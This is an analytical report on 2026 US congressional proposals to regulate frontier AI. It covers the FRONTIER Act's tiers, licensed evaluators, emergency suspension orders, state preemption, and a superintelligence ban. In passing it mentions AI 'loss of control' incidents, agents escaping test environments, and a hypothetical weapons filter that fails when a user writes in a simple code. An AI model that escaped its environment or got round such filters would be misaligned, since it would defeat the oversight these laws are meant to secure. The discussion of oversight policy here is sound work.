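Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026 with three cosponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and those in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

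| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and register with the government |
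| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

The bill's upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A company that spent $5 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, even though the bill also covers the risks of models used only inside a company.

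The bill borrows heavily from California's SB 53 but fixes several of its weaknesses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by following a plan that committed it to almost nothing. SB 53 leaves unclear whether each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Under the bill it would, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a safeguard missing for 90 days could cost a company up to $90 million.

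Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident, including "loss of control" of a model, require no harm. Under this definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided SB 53 did not cover.

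### Evaluators and what they can require

The Under Secretary would license private evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Each very large developer would hire one, give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and receive a report at least every six months. The evaluator would send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not tone it down first.

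Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence but can require much less of developers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is

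0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

If the model's anticipated benefits are worth $20 billion, it easily passes the bill's test. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk, reducing expected losses by $250 million. Hand's formula would require the safeguard because it costs far less than the harm it prevents, but the bill's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could still include the safeguard, but changing the definition would be simpler.

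When an evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections. It penalizes companies that fail to hire an evaluator, provide access or file their responses. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer to evaluators rather than developers.

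Developers would choose their own evaluators, so they would have a reason to look for lenient ones. The bill would discourage leniency by revoking an evaluator's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. A cautious evaluator might respond by listing every conceivable flaw, which would make it hard for officials to tell which ones mattered.

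People hurt in a disaster could rarely sue the evaluator, because they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence and could recover only for death or serious physical injury. The sponsors had some reason to include this protection, since a small nonprofit could not survive a claim over a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But it leaves fear of losing the license as the evaluator's main incentive to be careful, so the Under Secretary needs enough staff to notice careless evaluators.

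The bill does little to provide that staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the office responsible for all this. The bill's only funding for the office is registration fees, which are meant to cover the cost of the registry. According to the legal research group LawAI, an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for the federal center that would have run a similar system.

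### An emergency order, step by step

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for this.
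2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the matter and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.
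4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

A company that violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer could face a suspension of up to 45 days before any court could review the order itself, although it could bring a constitutional claim sooner. That is a long time when a competitor might release a better model the next week, and a hostile administration could use a provisional order to punish a company it disliked. The sponsors partly guarded against this by requiring the secretary to send Congress every order within three days and by preventing a second provisional order on the same facts. But if courts could review orders earlier, a judge might pause an order against a dangerous model for a month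 to study the evidence, which could defeat the order's purpose.

Much would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be imminent but the disaster need not be. A model that could help someone build a weapon arguably presents that risk from the day of its release, even if an attack would take two years to prepare. A developer would argue for a narrower reading and might win, because the definition is loose.

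The sponsors made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders. It would also be hard to reconcile with a separate bill by Representative Ted Lieu, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

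### Trahan's revisions and two outlines

In November, Trahan proposed revisions to the July bill that addressed two of its main weaknesses. Developers would be assigned evaluators instead of choosing their own, and the government could issue corrective orders backed by civil penalties. An evaluator that did not depend on the developer for its next contract would find it easier to report unfavorable results. But few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so a developer might be assigned one that lacked the right skills or also worked for its closest competitor.

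Corrective orders are probably the more important change. Under the July text, an official who learns of a serious danger that is not imminent can demand another assessment but has no clear power to make the company fix the problem.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They had not finished the bill's text, and Beyer said they were still seeking expert advice. The outline provides for safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, emphasized having "an outside set of eyes" check developers' work.

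Cantwell had released a six-point framework on October 7, also without legislative text. It would have NIST write safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as agents that escape from their test environments. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. This is a big change from the bill for *voluntary* testing standards that the senator cosponsored earlier in the year.

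Continuous testing suits these products better than a single test before release, because developers keep changing a model and users keep finding new uses for it. But Cantwell did not specify what would happen to a model that failed. Her aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism would be worked out as the framework became a bill and could include civil or criminal penalties.

### A ban on superintelligence

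The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI, which usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

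The second part makes sense because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. But warning signs of superintelligence appear, by definition, in less capable systems. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use.

The objection is serious, but it is a better reason to rewrite the list than to reject any ban. The sponsors could exempt products already on sale, or require several traits to appear together at a measured level. A company would still want to know whether a model would be illegal before spending billions to train it, and it can't always predict what the model will be able to do.

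In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would also be hard to define. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a law would have to distinguish a researcher using a tool from a model directing the development of its successor. Cantwell's milder framework would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement".

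### One national rule or a federal minimum

Nearly all these proposals raise the question of what should happen to state laws. President Trump tried to answer it before Congress did, with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and called for a draft federal law that would displace many state AI laws but not those on child safety.

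The order could not displace any state law by itself. Only a valid federal law or regulation can do that, and courts decide what state law it displaces. California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order.

In June 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. The FRONTIER Act later developed from this draft.

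Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the strongest state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. But the draft's transparency and audit requirements would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress failed to renew them, states could legislate again, but there would be no federal duties in the meantime.

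The FRONTIER Act's restriction on states has no time limit and covers a narrower subject. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. The word "new" is ambiguous, but the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws. The bill also says that states may not "enforce" such requirements, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead describes the Act as taking precedence over new state laws.

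The list of subjects would clearly cover a state law requiring developers to publish a safety plan. It might not cover a law requiring them to take reasonable care, like the central duty in California's vetoed SB 1047, because that duty is not about disclosure, audits or reports. The bill could therefore displace the milder kind of law, which developers have come to accept, while still allowing states to pass the stricter kind they defeated in California.

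The best argument for one national rule is that developers cannot sensibly build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the terms for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has most of the expertise on weapons and foreign spies. Finally, states could impose conflicting requirements. For example, one might require developers to publish test results that another requires them to keep secret.

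So far, though, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are much alike. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft closely tracked them. A company can meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere at little cost. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for chatbot laws, whose definitions vary widely, but the FRONTIER Act would not override state laws that protect children.

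Supporters of a federal floor want states to be free to set stricter rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

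State enforcement also protects against a federal government that doesn't enforce its own law. The FRONTIER Act partly preserves this protection by letting state attorneys general sue for some violations. But if the US attorney general sues first, states cannot sue over the same violations, so an administration friendly to a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

By November, proposals in Congress had moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Trahan's revisions would also keep stronger state laws. Companies would lose some of the simplicity they want, but this is the safer choice while nobody knows which safeguards work. If Congress preempts state laws with a poor national rule, there will be no better state law to learn from.

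### A fault found a month before launch

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on March 1. On January 30, its outside evaluator reports that the filter against requests about biological weapons fails whenever a user writes in a simple code. The company thinks the danger is small and wants to launch on time and repair the filter in April.

The table shows what the government could do if each proposal were already fully in force.

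| Proposal | Form | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate talks | Reported terms only | Ask for proof of reasonable steps and block the release, subject to a court challenge |
| Warner's bill | Introduced bill | Examine the model from January 15; early access alone would not delay the launch |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced bill | Suspend the release if the risk is imminent; otherwise review the reports and demand another assessment |
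| Trahan's revisions, November | Proposed changes to the July bill | Order the company to correct the filter and seek civil penalties |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Stop the model if the danger is serious and immediate |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles | Test the model against federal standards, with the consequences of failure undecided |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Introduced bill | Stop the project even without the fault, if the ban or the pause covers the model |

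Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, what happens to the model's release depends almost entirely on how the evaluator describes the fault. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, by February 2. The secretary could issue a provisional order the next day and keep the model off the market until March 20. A final order issued on March 20 would last until June 18, and the secretary could renew it.

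If the evaluator calls the fault serious but not imminent, the company has until February 13 to say what it will do, and it could answer that it will repair the filter in April. The evaluator would have until February 20 to call this inadequate, and the company's full report to the Under Secretary would be due on March 1, the day of the launch. The company could then release the model even with the evaluator's negative opinion on file.

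The government's one other option would depend on the company's own framework. If the company had promised there not to release a model with a broken weapons filter, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that promise and seek $1 million for each day of violation. A company with a vaguer framework might avoid this, unless the federal minimum requirements covered such releases.

A corrective order fits this case much better than an emergency suspension. Officials could require a working filter before March 1 without having to halt the whole project or claim that a disaster was imminent. The evaluator could be wrong, so the company should be able to contest the order quickly, perhaps by having a second evaluator repeat the test. Most faults will probably be like this one, and a government that can act only in emergencies will have to exaggerate some of them or leave them uncorrected.

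### Before the new Congress

Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce any of these bills still pending when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The Senate negotiators do not appear to have reached a deal in the lame-duck session by early December.

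The Democrats' victory in the November midterms should help the proposals that keep state laws, which most Democratic sponsors prefer. But Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors need either his agreement or many Republican votes. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is a start, but the act is still an outline, and sponsoring it is much easier for a Republican than voting against the president.

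The sponsors also have to turn their outlines into law. Beyer and his colleagues still have to produce a bill text, and Cantwell has to choose a penalty. Meanwhile, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets, and developers will have to comply with it whatever Congress does later.
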